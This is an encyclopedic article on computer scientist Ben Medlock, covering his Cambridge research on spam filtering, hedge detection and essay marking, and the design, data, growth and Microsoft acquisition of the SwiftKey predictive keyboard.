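# Ben Medlock: Language Research, SwiftKey and Views on Artificial Intelligence

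## What did Ben Medlock research at Cambridge?

Ben Medlock, a British computer scientist, researched natural language processing (NLP) at Cambridge. NLP is the use of computer programs to analyse or produce human language. He later co-founded SwiftKey, which made a predictive keyboard for phones, in 2008 and was its chief technology officer until Microsoft bought it in 2016.

According to his own CV, Medlock took a computer science degree at Durham from 1999 to 2002, then a one-year MPhil in speech and language processing at Cambridge. In 2004 he began a PhD at Cambridge under Ted Briscoe, a researcher at the university's Computer Laboratory. He submitted the dissertation in September 2007, and the laboratory published it as a technical report in June 2008.

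Medlock's dissertation, *Investigating classification for natural language processing tasks* (2008), is about classifiers, programs that assign each item to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and genuine mail. A classifier estimates its sorting rule from examples that people have already labelled. Medlock tried this approach on four tasks: topic classification, spam filtering, anonymisation and hedge classification (finding the sentences in scientific papers where the writer is speculating).

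For topic classification, Medlock used Reuters news stories and asked what makes two topics hard to tell apart. The more the word frequencies of two topics differed, the more accurately a classifier separated them. He had also expected pairs of adjacent words to help separate similar topics, but they hardly did, and he wrote that his hypothesis had "proved to be ill-founded". For instance, the word "import" is enough to tell stories about foreign markets from stories about domestic ones, and knowing that the import was sugar adds nothing.

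Medlock researched anonymisation, a task that NLP researchers had barely studied. It requires more than spotting names, because a phrase such as "the long jump record holder" can also identify a person, and whether "Cambridge" is sensitive depends on the email it appears in. Medlock collected about 2,500 personal emails spanning seven years, replaced the real names with invented ones of the same kind, and released the result as the Informal Text Anonymisation Corpus. Because users would differ on what counts as sensitive, he designed a program that learns interactively from each user. It groups words that occur in similar grammatical settings and asks the user for one decision on the whole group. Performance levelled off after about ten minutes of answers. He still thought a person would have to check the output, and estimated that reviewing the 5% of cases closest to the program's decision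 boundary would remove about two-thirds of its errors.

### The spam filter

Medlock's filter rests on language models. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, and so can estimate which word comes next. The simplest useful kind is the n-gram model, which predicts a word from the n−1 words before it. A bigram model (n = 2) looks back one word. To estimate the probability of "here" after "click", it counts the occurrences of "click" in its training text and takes the share of them in which "here" follows. The probability of a whole message is the product over its words:

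P(t₁, …, tₖ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₖ | tₖ₋₁)

Raw counts soon fail because any word pair that never occurred in the training text has probability zero, which makes the probability of the whole message zero. Smoothing fixes this by taking a little probability from pairs that did occur and spreading it over those that didn't, based on how common the second word is by itself. Medlock devised his own rule for how much to take, which he called confidence discounting. It takes a larger share from a pair that occurred once, since that may be an accident, than from a pair that occurred many times.

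To turn language models into a classifier, he trained one set on spam and another on genuine mail, and asked which class the words of a new message fitted better. Bayes' rule converts the answer into a probability for each class C, given a document D:

P(C | D) = P(C) × P(D | C) / P(D)

Medlock kept the denominator, which many classifiers leave out because it is the same for every class and doesn't affect which one scores highest. His filter scored the subject line and the body separately, then combined the scores by interpolation, a weighted average. The raw probability of a long body is much smaller than that of a five-word subject line, so averaging the two makes sense only after dividing by the denominator has put them on the same scale.

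He then used interpolation a second time, and this is the part of the thesis that matters most for his later career. Much of what marks out spam is the same for everybody, but each person's genuine mail is different, and spam itself keeps changing. So the filter keeps two sets of language models. The static models come from a large body of mail and stay as they are. The dynamic models come from a small amount of one user's mail, and the filter retrains them as more arrives. It chooses the class C with the highest value of

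λₛ Pₛ(C | D) + λ_d P_d(C | D)

where Pₛ is the static estimate, P_d the dynamic one, and the two λs are weights that add up to one. The same division of labour returns in SwiftKey's prediction engine.

Testing this required realistic email, which was scarce. In LingSpam, the collection most researchers used, all the genuine messages came from a linguistics newsgroup. Medlock persuaded fifteen friends and colleagues to donate their genuine email, added spam mostly from a public archive, and called the result GenSpam. Software replaced names, numbers and addresses with placeholders, then he and a colleague went through every genuine message by hand. The training set has 8,018 genuine and 31,235 spam messages. An adaptation set, used to train the dynamic models, has another 300 of each, and the test set has 754 genuine and 797 spam messages. The adaptation and test messages came from two people's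 inboxes, so the experiment only approximates a filter that adapts to one person.

Losing a genuine message is much worse than letting spam through, so Medlock ran a strict test as well as an ordinary one. In the strict test, he biased each classifier until it lost no more than one genuine message in 200. He compared his classifier with three standard ones: naive Bayes, the support vector machine and Bayesian logistic regression. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, the share of all test messages it sorted correctly.

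| Training data | Ordinary test: Medlock's bigram model | Ordinary test: best rival | Strict test: Medlock's bigram model | Strict test: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training set only | 0.9684 | 0.9452 | 0.9123 | 0.9007 |
| Adaptation set only | 0.9665 | 0.9787 | 0.9433 | 0.9542 |
| Both | 0.9794 | 0.9607 | 0.9813 | 0.9478 |

The combined model scored 0.9813 on the strict test, compared with 0.9542 for the best rival under any conditions. It wrongly blocked three genuine messages and let through 26 of the 797 spam messages. The best rival with access to the same combined data let through 78.

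In the middle row, where the classifiers had only the 600 adaptation messages, a rival beat Medlock's model on both tests. This suggests that the language models gained from combining the two sources rather than from simply being better classifiers. The rivals had no comparable way to combine them. Medlock merged the two sets for them, which left 600 highly relevant messages among some 39,000 others. He recognised this problem and suggested training a separate support vector machine on each source and interpolating their outputs. Without that experiment, the result was clearer evidence for keeping personal and general data separate than for using n-grams.

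The adaptation set was too small to estimate λₛ and λ_d, the weights of the static and dynamic models, so Medlock set them equal, the choice that assumes least. When he varied them on the ordinary test, accuracy peaked when they were equal. On LingSpam, which had no personal mail to adapt to, the bigram model made about 30% fewer errors than the best published system, but both made so few errors that the difference was not statistically significant.

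The organisers of a spam-filtering track at TREC, a US series of text-retrieval evaluations, asked Medlock about including GenSpam in their test suite. It was incompatible because his agreements with the donors had required him to discard some of the header information. By the time he finished his thesis, he thought mainstream spam research was leaving universities because companies held billions of messages, more than any academic could collect.

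### Speculation in scientific papers

The fourth task led to Medlock's best-known paper from the doctorate. *Weakly Supervised Learning for Hedge Classification in Scientific Literature* (Medlock and Briscoe, 2007) opens with two invented findings. In the first, "our results prove that XfK89 inhibits Felin-9", while in the second the results only "suggest" that XfK89 "might inhibit" it. A program that collects gene interactions from the literature should record the first but treat the second with caution, even though the two sentences are nearly the same. The practical aim was to help curators who fill gene databases by hand.

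Labelling sentences takes expert time, and Medlock and Briscoe had few labels. They did have 5,579 full papers on the genetics of the fruit fly. They set six aside as a test set, with 380 speculative sentences and 1,157 others, and drew 300,000 unlabelled sentences from the rest. Their program had to grow its own training set from a small beginning:

1. Collect seed sentences for each class. For the speculative class, Medlock and Briscoe took every sentence containing "suggest" or "likely", 6,423 in all. For the other class no such shortcut exists, because what defines it is the absence of hedging. They drew 8,830 sentences at random and spent a couple of hours weeding out speculative ones, which left 7,541.
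2. From the current sets, estimate how strongly each word points to speculation, and score every unlabelled sentence by its five most suspicious words.
3. Move the 300 or so highest-scoring sentences into the speculative set and the same number of lowest-scoring ones into the other.
4. Re-estimate and repeat.

This can work because hedging words tend to occur together. In the thesis, Medlock reports that "might" occurred in 3.7% of the sentences that contained "suggest", against 1.2% of sentences overall. A program that starts with "suggest" will therefore learn to treat "might" as a sign of hedging too, and can then use it to find sentences that contain neither seed word. The word list again depended on the amount of smoothing. Without any, the top of the list filled with rare strings such as "interactswith", a typographical error that happened to occur in a speculative sentence. Common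 words like "these" and "results" rose to the top when there was too much smoothing.

Earlier researchers had found it hard to grade speculation as strong or weak, so it was unclear whether people would agree on what counts as a hedge. Medlock and a genetics expert independently labelled the test set, following written guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect), was 0.93. A stricter measure, based only on the speculative sentences, gave 0.83. Most of the disagreements were oversights, and correcting them raised the figures to 0.98 and 0.97. As Medlock and Briscoe point out, the corrected scores no longer reflect independent labelling, so the true level of agreement lies between these and the original scores.

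They scored the program by its break-even point, the value at which precision and recall are equal. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are speculative, and recall is the share of speculative sentences that the program flags. Raising the threshold for flagging usually improves precision but lowers recall. After 150 rounds the program reached about 0.76, compared with 0.60 for a list of keywords that Light and colleagues had published in 2004. That is a large improvement for a few hours of human labour, though a curator relying on the program would still have missed about one speculative sentence in four.

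By the end of his doctorate, Medlock had raised the score to about 0.82, mainly by reducing words to their stems and adding pairs of adjacent words. Pairs had been useless for news topics, but they helped here because "not known" signals a hedge although neither word does so alone. About a fifth of the hedges still missed were statements that something remains unclear, such as the role of a gene, and these look nothing like the seed sentences.

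Four words ("suggest", "likely", "may" and "might") were enough to find about 40% of the speculative sentences, but each further gain required a far more complex classifier because the remaining sentences used many different rare and odd constructions. Medlock wrote that "radically different models and representations may be required" to match a human expert across NLP. Such models now exist. A general-purpose large language model can label hedges, sort mail or mark an essay from a written instruction, without a purpose-built classifier, so Medlock's scores are now of historical interest.

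Other researchers soon used the fruit-fly sentences. György Szarvas chose his features more carefully, added outside dictionaries and scored 0.85, but only 0.76 on papers from a different source. Kilicoglu and Bergler (2008), in *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, also scored 0.85, using a weighted dictionary of hedging words and a set of grammatical patterns. They scored 0.82 on the second source, which suggests that knowledge of grammar transferred better than statistics from one field's papers. They kept Medlock and Briscoe's test set and guidelines but rejected the automatically generated training set, which they considered noisy and biased towards the two seed words, and labelled 521 sentences by hand instead.

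### Marking English exams

After his doctorate, Medlock kept working with Briscoe, now for iLexIR, a Cambridge language-technology company that Briscoe had co-founded. They worked on automatically marking essays written by people learning English. *Automated assessment of ESOL free text examinations* (Briscoe, Medlock and Andersen, 2010) describes a first system, developed with Cambridge ESOL, the university's examiner for learners of English. The same three hold a patent on exam marking. *A New Dataset and Method for Automatically Grading ESOL Texts* (Yannakoudakis, Briscoe and Medlock, 2011) is the better-known account of the work.

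Earlier systems mostly treated marking as classification or regression: they predicted a grade for each essay in isolation. Yannakoudakis and colleagues trained theirs to rank. The program turns each script into a list of numbers x, and looks for a list of weights w such that, whenever examiners marked script i above script j,

w · (xᵢ − xⱼ) > 0

holds for as many pairs as possible. Multiplying a new script's numbers by the weights gives it a score and hence a place in the order. The numbers describe language, not subject matter: words and word pairs, parts of speech, grammatical constructions, the distance between grammatically related words, and length. There is also an estimate of the error rate, for which the program counts every three-word sequence that appears neither in a two-billion-word collection of English nor often enough in the scripts of high-scoring candidates.

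They trained it on 1,141 scripts from the 2000 sitting of the First Certificate in English, an upper-intermediate exam, and tested it on 97 scripts from 2001. Its scores correlated with the official marks at 0.741 on Pearson's measure, which compares the values, and 0.773 on Spearman's, which compares only their order. A regression model with the same features reached 0.697 and 0.706, so ranking helped. To provide an upper bound, four senior examiners re-marked the 97 scripts, and their marks correlated with the official ones at 0.796 and 0.792 on average.

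The program falls further short of the ceiling when the comparison includes the examiners' new marks. Its average Pearson correlation with the official marks and the four examiners was 0.723, while each examiner's average correlation with the other markers, including the program, was between 0.782 and 0.823. The program also did not assess whether an essay answered the question or was coherent, so well-formed sentences in random order could get a higher mark than they deserved. This is a serious weakness in an exam for which candidates can memorise sentences.

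Yannakoudakis and colleagues released the scripts, with their marks and hand-tagged language errors, as the first public dataset for the task. Researchers soon used them to work on that weakness by training systems to judge whether a text is coherent. Each candidate had written two texts, so later researchers also used the set to test whether a program marks essays better when it is told which ones share an author.

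## How did the SwiftKey keyboard predict words?

When Medlock and Jonathan Reynolds founded SwiftKey in 2008, phone makers still designed text entry mainly around a nine-key pad, with three or four letters on each key. Software used dictionaries to guess the intended word. T9, from Tegic Communications, found the words that fitted a sequence of keys and always offered them in the same order. Motorola's iTAP put the most recently used word first, even if the user nearly always wanted another. BlackBerry's SureType and Nuance's XT9 ranked words by how often they occurred, and Zi Technology's eZiText could also suggest phrases the user had often typed.

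This survey of the competition comes from *System and method for inputting text into electronic devices* (Spencer, Creed and colleagues, 2016), a patent that names Medlock as one of its four inventors. TouchType, the company behind SwiftKey, filed it in June 2014 as an extension of two applications from 2009. The earlier application, dated 30 March 2009, led to a patent of the same name by Medlock and Reynolds (2017). The 2014 filing fully describes the engine, including several optional parts, but doesn't identify which of them reached the app.

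### From a tap to a word

On a touchscreen, a finger often lands between keys, so the engine doesn't commit itself to one letter. It measures the distance d from the tap to the centre of each nearby key and gives closer letters a higher probability:

p(letter) = (1/d) / (sum of 1/d over all the nearby letters)

In Spencer and colleagues' example, a tap lands 0.05 units from the centre of "h", 0.25 from "g", 0.3 from "j" and 0.45 from "n". Including three keys farther away, the values of 1/d, where d is the distance, add up to 34.41. The letter "h" gets 20/34.41 = 0.58, "g" gets 0.12, "j" 0.10 and "n" 0.065 (misprinted in the patent as 0.65).

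A tap can also stand for more than one character. If "m" has some chance of meaning an apostrophe followed by "m", the program can turn "im" into "I'm". If "c" has a 0.1 chance of meaning "cc", someone who types "aco" can still get "accommodation". Allowing for any missing letter after every tap would catch more mistakes but greatly increase the number of possibilities to search.

The program then looks for words in a letter tree, or trie, in which each branch is a letter and each path from the root spells a word. It follows every path that matches a possible reading of the taps and multiplies the probabilities along each one. Suppose the first tap is certainly "I", the second is equally likely to mean "l" or an apostrophe and "l", and the third means "l" with probability 0.2. Then "Ill" and "I'll" both score 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Because the scores are equal, the program uses the preceding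 words to choose between them.

For those, the engine uses an n-gram map, a second tree whose branches are whole words. After "in the", the program follows the branch for "in", then the one for "the", and finds continuations such as "morning", "first" and "future", each with a probability. If two words of context produce too few candidates, the program uses one word, then none. A marker for the start of a sentence serves as context when the user has typed nothing, which is why the first suggestions can be "Hi" or "Dear" instead of "of".

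Phones had little memory, so the map stores each word as a short number and each probability p in one byte, by rounding 10 × |log p|. With natural logarithms, 0.06 becomes 28, which converts back to about 0.061. To save time, the program reads only a fixed number of continuations, starting with the most common words in the language overall. It can miss a word that is rare in general but likely in that context.

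Finally, the program keeps the words that appear in both sets and multiplies their two probabilities. To continue the tap near "h" with invented figures, suppose the context gives "house" a probability of 0.01 and "garden" 0.06. Their scores are:

- "house": 0.58 × 0.01 = 0.0058
- "garden": 0.12 × 0.06 = 0.0072

"Garden" has the higher score, although the finger landed on "h". If the next tap gives "o" a probability of 0.6 and "a" only 0.02, the score for "house" becomes about 0.0035, far above about 0.00014 for "garden". Context has the most influence in the first letter or two.

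This is close to Bayes' rule, which Medlock had used in his spam filter. The context sets the starting odds, and the taps revise them. Strictly, the rule needs the probability of the tap given the letter, but the distance formula gives the probability of the letter given the tap. The two are proportional only if every letter was equally likely before the tap.

Longer contexts would take too much memory in the map, so the inventors proposed keeping them in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set but occasionally gives a false positive. They adopted a version published by Talbot and Osborne in 2007 that also estimates frequency. Suppose a user has typed "Hope to see you" and pressed a key shared by "v", "x" and "z". The map, using "see you", might return "very", "visit" and "x". The program then looks up "to see you very" and the other four-word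 sequences in the Bloom filter, and reorders the candidates.

Another optional filter draws on Medlock's doctoral thesis, which the patent cites in book form. After "was awarded a", the next word could be "penalty" or "grant", depending on whether the subject is football or finance. A classifier estimates the topic of the whole text and of each candidate word, and the program gives a small bonus to the candidates that best match the text's topic.

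The consumer app may have been simpler than this. According to Engadget's *SwiftKey's latest keyboard is powered by a neural network* (2015), the n-gram engine read only the last two words, which is consistent with using the map alone, without a Bloom filter to add another word of context.

### General and personal models

The keyboard runs several language models at once. The static models are built from general English or a particular kind of writing, such as email, and the dynamic model is built from the user's own typing. The 2009 design puts every model's predictions into one list, ordered by probability. If two models predict the same word, it uses the higher probability, whereas Medlock's spam filter averaged its static and dynamic estimates.

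Using the highest probability instead of the average can change which word ranks first. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that one model gives "soon" 0.10 and the other doesn't predict it, while both give "later" 0.08. Averaging with equal weights puts "later" first, at 0.08 against 0.05. The merged list puts "soon" first, at 0.10, even though only one model predicted it. But the rule saves memory, because TouchType could delete many entries from one static model wherever another had a higher probability for the same sequence.

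The dynamic model stores counts and works out probabilities when it needs them. At the end of each sentence it adds one to the count for every word the user typed, both alone and after each length of context. To stop a handful of uses from producing a high probability, it adds a smoothing constant, 500 in the patent's example, to the total:

P(word | context) = uses of the word after that context / (all words typed after that context + 500)

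If the user has chosen a word 5 times out of 20, the estimate is 5/520, or about 0.01, instead of 0.25. If the user has chosen it 100 times out of 200, the estimate is 100/700, or about 0.14, instead of 0.5.

With a constant of 500, the keyboard learns slowly, especially when it uses only the higher of the two estimates. If the static model gives a word a probability of 0.05, a user who chose that word every time would have to type it 27 times in that context before the personal estimate overtook the general one. A new word, such as a friend's surname that is missing from the static models, can appear sooner because it has few competitors once the user has typed its first letters. Spencer and colleagues treat 500 as a matter of choice, so the app may well have learned faster.

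Their 2014 filing adds models for particular contexts, such as one recipient, one app, a place or a time of day. A model trained only on messages to one person has seen little text, and its estimates are unreliable. One proposed remedy is the weighted average from the thesis:

P = (1 − λ) P_general + λ P_context

The thesis used equal weights, but here λ can differ from word to word. One option is to divide the word's count in the context model by its count in the general model. If the general model covers everything the user types, and 30 of the user's 40 uses of "love" were in messages to one person, λ for "love" is 0.75 when the user writes to that person again.

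The inventors also describe a method that uses fewer computing resources and needs no new models. For each recipient, the program keeps a weight for each existing model and raises it slightly whenever the user enters one of that model's predictions. A bilingual user who writes to their mother in French would see more French suggestions in messages to her.

### Where the training data came from

An n-gram model needs a great deal of text. In *Natural Language Processing for Text Prediction and Feedback (TPAF)*, a case study for the UK's national assessment of university research, the University of Cambridge claims that it supplied both the text and the underlying methods for SwiftKey. By this account, a project between the university and iLexIR, Ted Briscoe's company, used Europe's particle-physics computing grid to collect about a trillion words of web text as five-word sequences with their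 frequencies. Briscoe and Medlock, who was then also working for iLexIR, used the data to train the prototype of SwiftKey's engine.

The university's date for the research, "from 2011 onwards", doesn't fit the other dates. SwiftKey went on sale in July 2010, and Medlock had finished his spam filter, which the university lists as an application of the research, in 2007. The date is probably a mistake rather than a reason to reject the whole account, because the university dates the grant for the data work to 2008–09.

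Other evidence also puts the data work before 2011. In *Camtology/iLexR Spider Plans*, Slater (2009) told fellow users of the grid on 16 April 2009 that iLexIR wanted a trillion-word collection to rival Google's. He estimated that building it would require visiting five billion links at about a second each, which would take some 200 days on the 300 processors available. His largest test had covered about two million links. The collection was still a plan more than two weeks after TouchType's first patent application, so it could have supplied the engine's probabilities but not its basic design.

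People from SwiftKey gave different accounts. When the company launched SwiftKey X, the 2011 version of its keyboard, its marketing chief told VentureBeat that "we made a copy of the internet". According to the article, SwiftKey rented the grid. A former SwiftKey engineer wrote in a post for the MIT Center for Civic Media that the keyboard began with Medlock's own experiment on the grid, before the Large Hadron Collider was running. All three accounts can be broadly true, since Medlock worked for both companies.

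The case study quotes one phrase from a 2019 letter by SwiftKey's former chief technology officer, the post Medlock had held, who confirmed that the data "made a huge difference at a critical early stage". This is good support for Cambridge's claim about the data, but not for the broader claim that the group's research provided SwiftKey's "foundational" techniques. The thesis does show an obvious debt to that research.

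After starting with web text, the engineers fine-tuned the models on collections of conversation and reduced each language to a file of about 3 MB. They also looked for private writing. Matias (2010), in *J. Nathan Matias Creative Portfolio, December 2010*, lists an anonymisation system he built at TouchType so that outsiders could donate samples of their language, much as Medlock's friends had donated their email for GenSpam.

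### Stephen Hawking's system

One SwiftKey user was the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost entirely paralysed and typed by moving a muscle in his cheek. Intel spent three years replacing his old software. According to SwiftKey engineer Joe Osborne, quoted in The Next Web (2014), the company joined the project about two years before the new system launched in December 2014.

Osborne's team built a model by hand from Hawking's emails, speeches and books instead of waiting for a dynamic model to learn from his slow typing. MacStories' *Stephen Hawking and SwiftKey* reported that the software could also analyse the book or lecture he was working on and adjust its predictions. The software offered ten words at a time instead of the usual three, according to MobileSyrup's *Intel is using SwiftKey to make communication easier for Stephen Hawking* (2014).

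Intel (2014) announced that Hawking now typed twice as fast and had to enter fewer than 20% of the characters himself. SwiftKey estimated that its technology had "roughly doubled" his speech rate, but Intel had also redesigned his menus and the way he selected commands, so prediction may not explain all of the increase. IBTimes UK's *Professor Stephen Hawking Launches New Speech System with Intel* gives his speed at the start of the project as less than one word a minute. Twice that is still extremely slow, but Hawking called the new system "life changing".

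### The move to neural networks

By 2015 the n-gram engine's main weakness was that it used too little context. Given "Meet you at the", it used only "at the" and suggested "moment", "end" and "same". Adding more words of context was impractical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences and 10,000 trillion four-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but even a trillion words of web text would miss many of the sensible ones.

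In October 2015 SwiftKey released Neural Alpha, a separate Android app that used a neural network instead. According to 9to5Google, Medlock wrote that the company had worked on the technology for years but had only recently made it run well on phones. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, which it learns from millions of sentences, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. In the usual design of such a model, the network also turns the preceding text into a list of numbers, h, and calculates

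P(w | context) = exp(v_w · h) / (sum of exp(v_u · h) over every word u in the vocabulary)

where v_w is the list for the word w. If "airport" and "hotel" have similar lists, a context that gives one a high score also gives the other a high score. The model can therefore predict "hotel" in a sentence where it has only ever seen "airport", while an n-gram model treats the two as unrelated entries. Microsoft's *SwiftKey just made it easier to say ‘bonjour’ to your European friends* (2016) adds that the network could recognise that "Let's meet at the airport" and "Let's chat at the office" have a similar structure. For "Meet you at the", the new app suggested "airport", "hotel" and "office".

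Neural Alpha had no personal model, however, and didn't always beat an old engine that had adapted to its user. It also ran on the phone's graphics chip, and Android phones used too many different graphics chips for SwiftKey to support. SwiftKey rewrote it to run on the main processor and added it to the main app in September 2016. According to Engadget's *SwiftKey for Android is now powered by a neural network* (2016), the company kept the customisable n-gram engine, ran both at once and showed the three most probable predictions.

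At first the n-gram engine's confidence was far too high compared with the network's, so the engineers had to rebalance the two. Afterward, the network supplied most predictions, and the n-gram engine took over for phrases the user typed often.

In 2015, SwiftKey claimed that its neural language model was the first built to run locally on a smartphone keyboard, as PhoneArena's *SwiftKey announces the first neural network keyboard* reported. That claim is plausible. In a 2016 blog post that Digital Trends quoted, SwiftKey made the broader claim that it was the first to use any neural network locally on a smartphone. This is wrong, since Google Translate was already using one for offline text recognition in 2015.

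Apple later adopted a neural model for its own keyboard. In *A look at Apple's new Transformer-powered predictive text model*, Willison (2024) reports that the model had 34 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and resembled GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

### Was it the first generative language model for the mass market?

In his CV, Medlock describes the keyboard as the "world's first mass market generative language model". The word "generative" is technically fair, though it now suggests a chatbot, because any model that predicts the next word can produce text if someone keeps accepting its suggestions. In the summer of 2010, SwiftKey's engineers found that the default predictions for a new user spelled out "I am a beautiful person", which nobody had programmed.

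The claim that SwiftKey was first is harder to defend, because earlier systems also used language models. T9 did not, since it matched keys to a fixed dictionary. But XT9 and SureType ranked words by frequency, which amounts to an n-gram model with n = 1, and eZiText could predict phrases. Dasher, an earlier Cambridge system in which the user steers a pointer through predicted letters, relied heavily on a language model, though its designers intended it mainly for disabled people. Machine translation services had also used n-gram models to produce text for the general public.

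The claim is too broad as worded, but it is reasonable if it means a popular phone keyboard that used the preceding words to predict the next one in any text, not just in stored phrases. The conference organiser RE•WORK's (2016) statement that Medlock "invented the intelligent keyboard" is also too broad, because the patent he co-wrote lists several earlier systems that predicted words and adapted to their users.

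## How did SwiftKey grow, and why was it sold to Microsoft?

The idea for SwiftKey came from Jonathan Reynolds. He had studied physics at Cambridge and joined the civil service, where he noticed colleagues struggling to type on their phones, according to Selwyn's *The predictable type* (2015), an article in his old college's magazine. In a 2017 interview, Business of Software's *Jon Reynolds*, he traced the idea to a meeting about restructuring Eurostar. He was taking the minutes while a highly paid adviser across the table typed on a BlackBerry. Reynolds thought it absurd that a phone should have a shrunken typewriter keyboard.

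Reynolds couldn't program, but he knew Medlock from university. Medlock happened to be visiting Reynolds's flatmate when he heard the idea, and he agreed to join. He became chief technology officer and wrote the code. Reynolds, as chief executive, handled everything else, from fundraising to VAT returns, so that Medlock could program as fast as possible.

A third founder, Chris Hill-Scott, was to design the interface. He was a director for ten weeks, from 13 August to 24 October 2008, according to company records cited in *SwiftKey founder Chris Hill-Scott 'sold his share of £170m Microsoft app'* (Sheffield, 2016). Newspapers later reported that he had taken a bicycle as payment for his shares. Reynolds remembered paying him money, although the founders thought the company was worth nothing then. Both accounts could be true, since GeekWire reported that Hill-Scott sold his shares to the other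 two founders and spent the money on a bicycle.

Companies House's *Company Overview for TOUCHTYPE LIMITED (06671487)* shows that TouchType was incorporated on 13 August 2008. Its founding is sometimes dated to 2009, perhaps because Reynolds kept his civil service job until March of that year.

The first outside money was a £15,000 grant from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. According to UKRI's *SwiftKey saves mobile phone users 100,000 years of typing time*, this grant let both men give up their jobs. Reynolds, however, recalled a first grant of £20,000 at the end of 2008, and said he worked on SwiftKey in the evenings and at weekends until a second arrived in March 2009. He, at least, seems to have needed both grants before giving up his job. The second was worth £50,000 and paid for a prototype, according to the UK government's *Keyboard app developer Swiftkey bought by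 Microsoft* (2016).

The founders originally wanted to replace the QWERTY layout. In tests, people typed faster on the early designs, but learning a new layout took more effort than most users would accept. After two or three prototypes, the founders went back to QWERTY and put three predictions above it, with the most likely one in the middle. They chose three because users found it hard to scan more.

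### From a paid app to a free one

SwiftKey first planned to license its software to phone makers, as the owners of T9 had done. Reynolds hoped that Nokia would pay about 50 cents a phone, for a contract worth $25 million. Manufacturers liked the demonstration, which ran on an iPod touch because the founders could afford nothing better, but doubted that people would want to use the keyboard. They told SwiftKey to prove that people would, and it did so with its app.

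Apple didn't allow replacement keyboards on the iPhone, so the founders chose Android. Android had only about 2% of the market in 2009, but Reynolds had heard that about 50 manufacturers were about to launch Android phones. In 2010, on the last day of the industry's annual congress, he and Medlock pitched to the company on the next stand, a London phone maker called INQ Mobile. INQ gave them their first contract, which helped pay for the app and let them grow from two people to ten.

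SwiftKey released the app in July 2010, at first as a public test version, and later charged about $4 for it. The app was priced in pounds, and at first many Americans couldn't buy it because their cards couldn't be charged in that currency. It still became the best-selling paid app on Android, which helped win over the manufacturers. Samsung took about three years to persuade. Sony, BlackBerry and Motorola also worked with SwiftKey, and most of its licensees put the prediction engine inside their own branded keyboards.

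Investors put $21.6 million into SwiftKey. GrowthBusiness' *SwiftKey closes $17.5 million Series B and relocates co-founder* reports $4.1 million over three rounds, starting with $1.25 million in September 2010 in a round led by Octopus Investments. The remaining $17.5 million came in 2013, in a round led by Index Ventures.

By then Reynolds had concluded that neither source of income would grow large enough. Being the top paid app brought in "single digit millions" of pounds a year, and the licensing market was smaller than he had expected. Meanwhile, apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram were becoming valuable because so many people used them. Reynolds came to think that licensing the engine without the SwiftKey name had been a strategic mistake, since people who typed on a Samsung keyboard had no reason to be loyal to SwiftKey.

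In June 2014 SwiftKey therefore dropped the $3.99 price and began selling decorative themes instead. VentureBeat (2014) reported that phone makers would now get the complete app under the SwiftKey name, and possibly a share of the revenue. The iPhone version followed in September, after Apple opened its phones to other companies' keyboards. Apple had given about three months' notice, and a team of four or five people met the deadline. Reynolds recalled about five million downloads in the first week or so.

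TouchType's revenue fell from £9.88 million in 2013 to £8.4 million in 2014, and the company went from a profit of £103,000 to a loss of £5.32 million, according to DW's *Microsoft buys SwiftKey* (2016). SwiftKey blamed the fall in revenue on the switch to a free app. The drop would probably have been larger without the licensing contracts, which ran for five years. Selling themes didn't replace the lost sales, and SwiftKey eventually gave the themes away too. Reynolds's later ideas for making money included offering a taxi to someone typing about meeting a friend, but these ideas depended on having far more users.

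### How many people used it?

SwiftKey's published figures measure different things, and the earliest are for downloads. UKRI gives more than 100,000 in the first week, while *Dr Ben Medlock and Jon Reynolds* (Startups Team, 2021) gives 50,000 on the first day and more than ten million in total by an unspecified date. The July 2010 release was a test version, so the early downloads weren't necessarily sales.

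The much larger figures are for devices that contained SwiftKey's software:

- About 150 million smartphones soon after the 2013 funding round, including most Samsung phones, according to Techonomy's *SwiftKey CTO Debuts Our “Three Questions” Video Series*.
- 200 million devices in June 2014, according to VentureBeat.
- More than 300 million in February 2016, according to Microsoft (2016).
- More than a billion "to date", according to a 2025 profile, Better Futures Programme's *Jon Reynolds*. This is a running total, so it presumably includes phones that people have since thrown away.

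None of these figures counts active users, because a phone could contain the engine without its owner knowing, or the owner could switch to another keyboard. Business of Software introduced Reynolds as the man behind a product with 300 million daily users, but in the interview he said only that "probably 300 million or so" used the technology. He also said the free app was meant to raise the number of people using SwiftKey under its own name from millions to tens of millions, so daily use of the app itself was probably far below 300 million.

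When the company was sold, its founders also said that it had saved users 100,000 years of typing. Microsoft attributed this figure to SwiftKey's own estimate, alongside nearly ten trillion saved keystrokes. Dividing one by the other gives about 0.32 seconds per keystroke:

100,000 years ≈ 3.16 trillion seconds

3.16 trillion seconds / 10 trillion keystrokes ≈ 0.32 seconds

That works out to about 38 words a minute, a plausible speed on a phone, so SwiftKey probably multiplied the number of keystrokes saved by a typical time per keystroke. It is less clear how the company counted the keystrokes.

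The calculation also leaves out the time people spend reading the suggestions. Researchers at Aalto University found that automatic correction clearly helped people type faster, but choosing suggested words did not. Reading and considering a suggestion often took longer than typing the remaining letters. SwiftKey offered both correction and suggestions, so it may well have saved a great deal of time, but 100,000 years is probably too high.

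### The sale

Microsoft announced on 3 February 2016 that it had agreed to buy SwiftKey, and completed the purchase on 1 March. Microsoft's head of technology and research, Harry Shum, wrote that the company wanted its software on every major platform, including its rivals' phones. It planned to combine SwiftKey with Word Flow, its own Windows keyboard, and to look for uses of the prediction technology in other products. Microsoft had recently bought several other phone apps, including the email app Acompli and the calendar app Sunrise.

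In May 2014, Medlock said that SwiftKey had received several approaches but was most excited about building a British company to rival Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The Business of Software interviewer read out this remark and asked Reynolds what had changed. Reynolds called it an aspiration and said the company had always been willing to talk to buyers.

At a conference in London after the sale, Medlock said the founders had never wanted to run a "maintenance business" and would carry on only while they were growing and exploring new ideas, VentureBeat reported. They weren't looking for a buyer when Microsoft first talked to them, a couple of years before the deal. The talks made them ask whether the part of the business that generated cash would keep growing and leave room for new research. They decided they had a better chance inside a larger company. Medlock thought SwiftKey had done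 "pretty much everything we could do as a tech startup in London".

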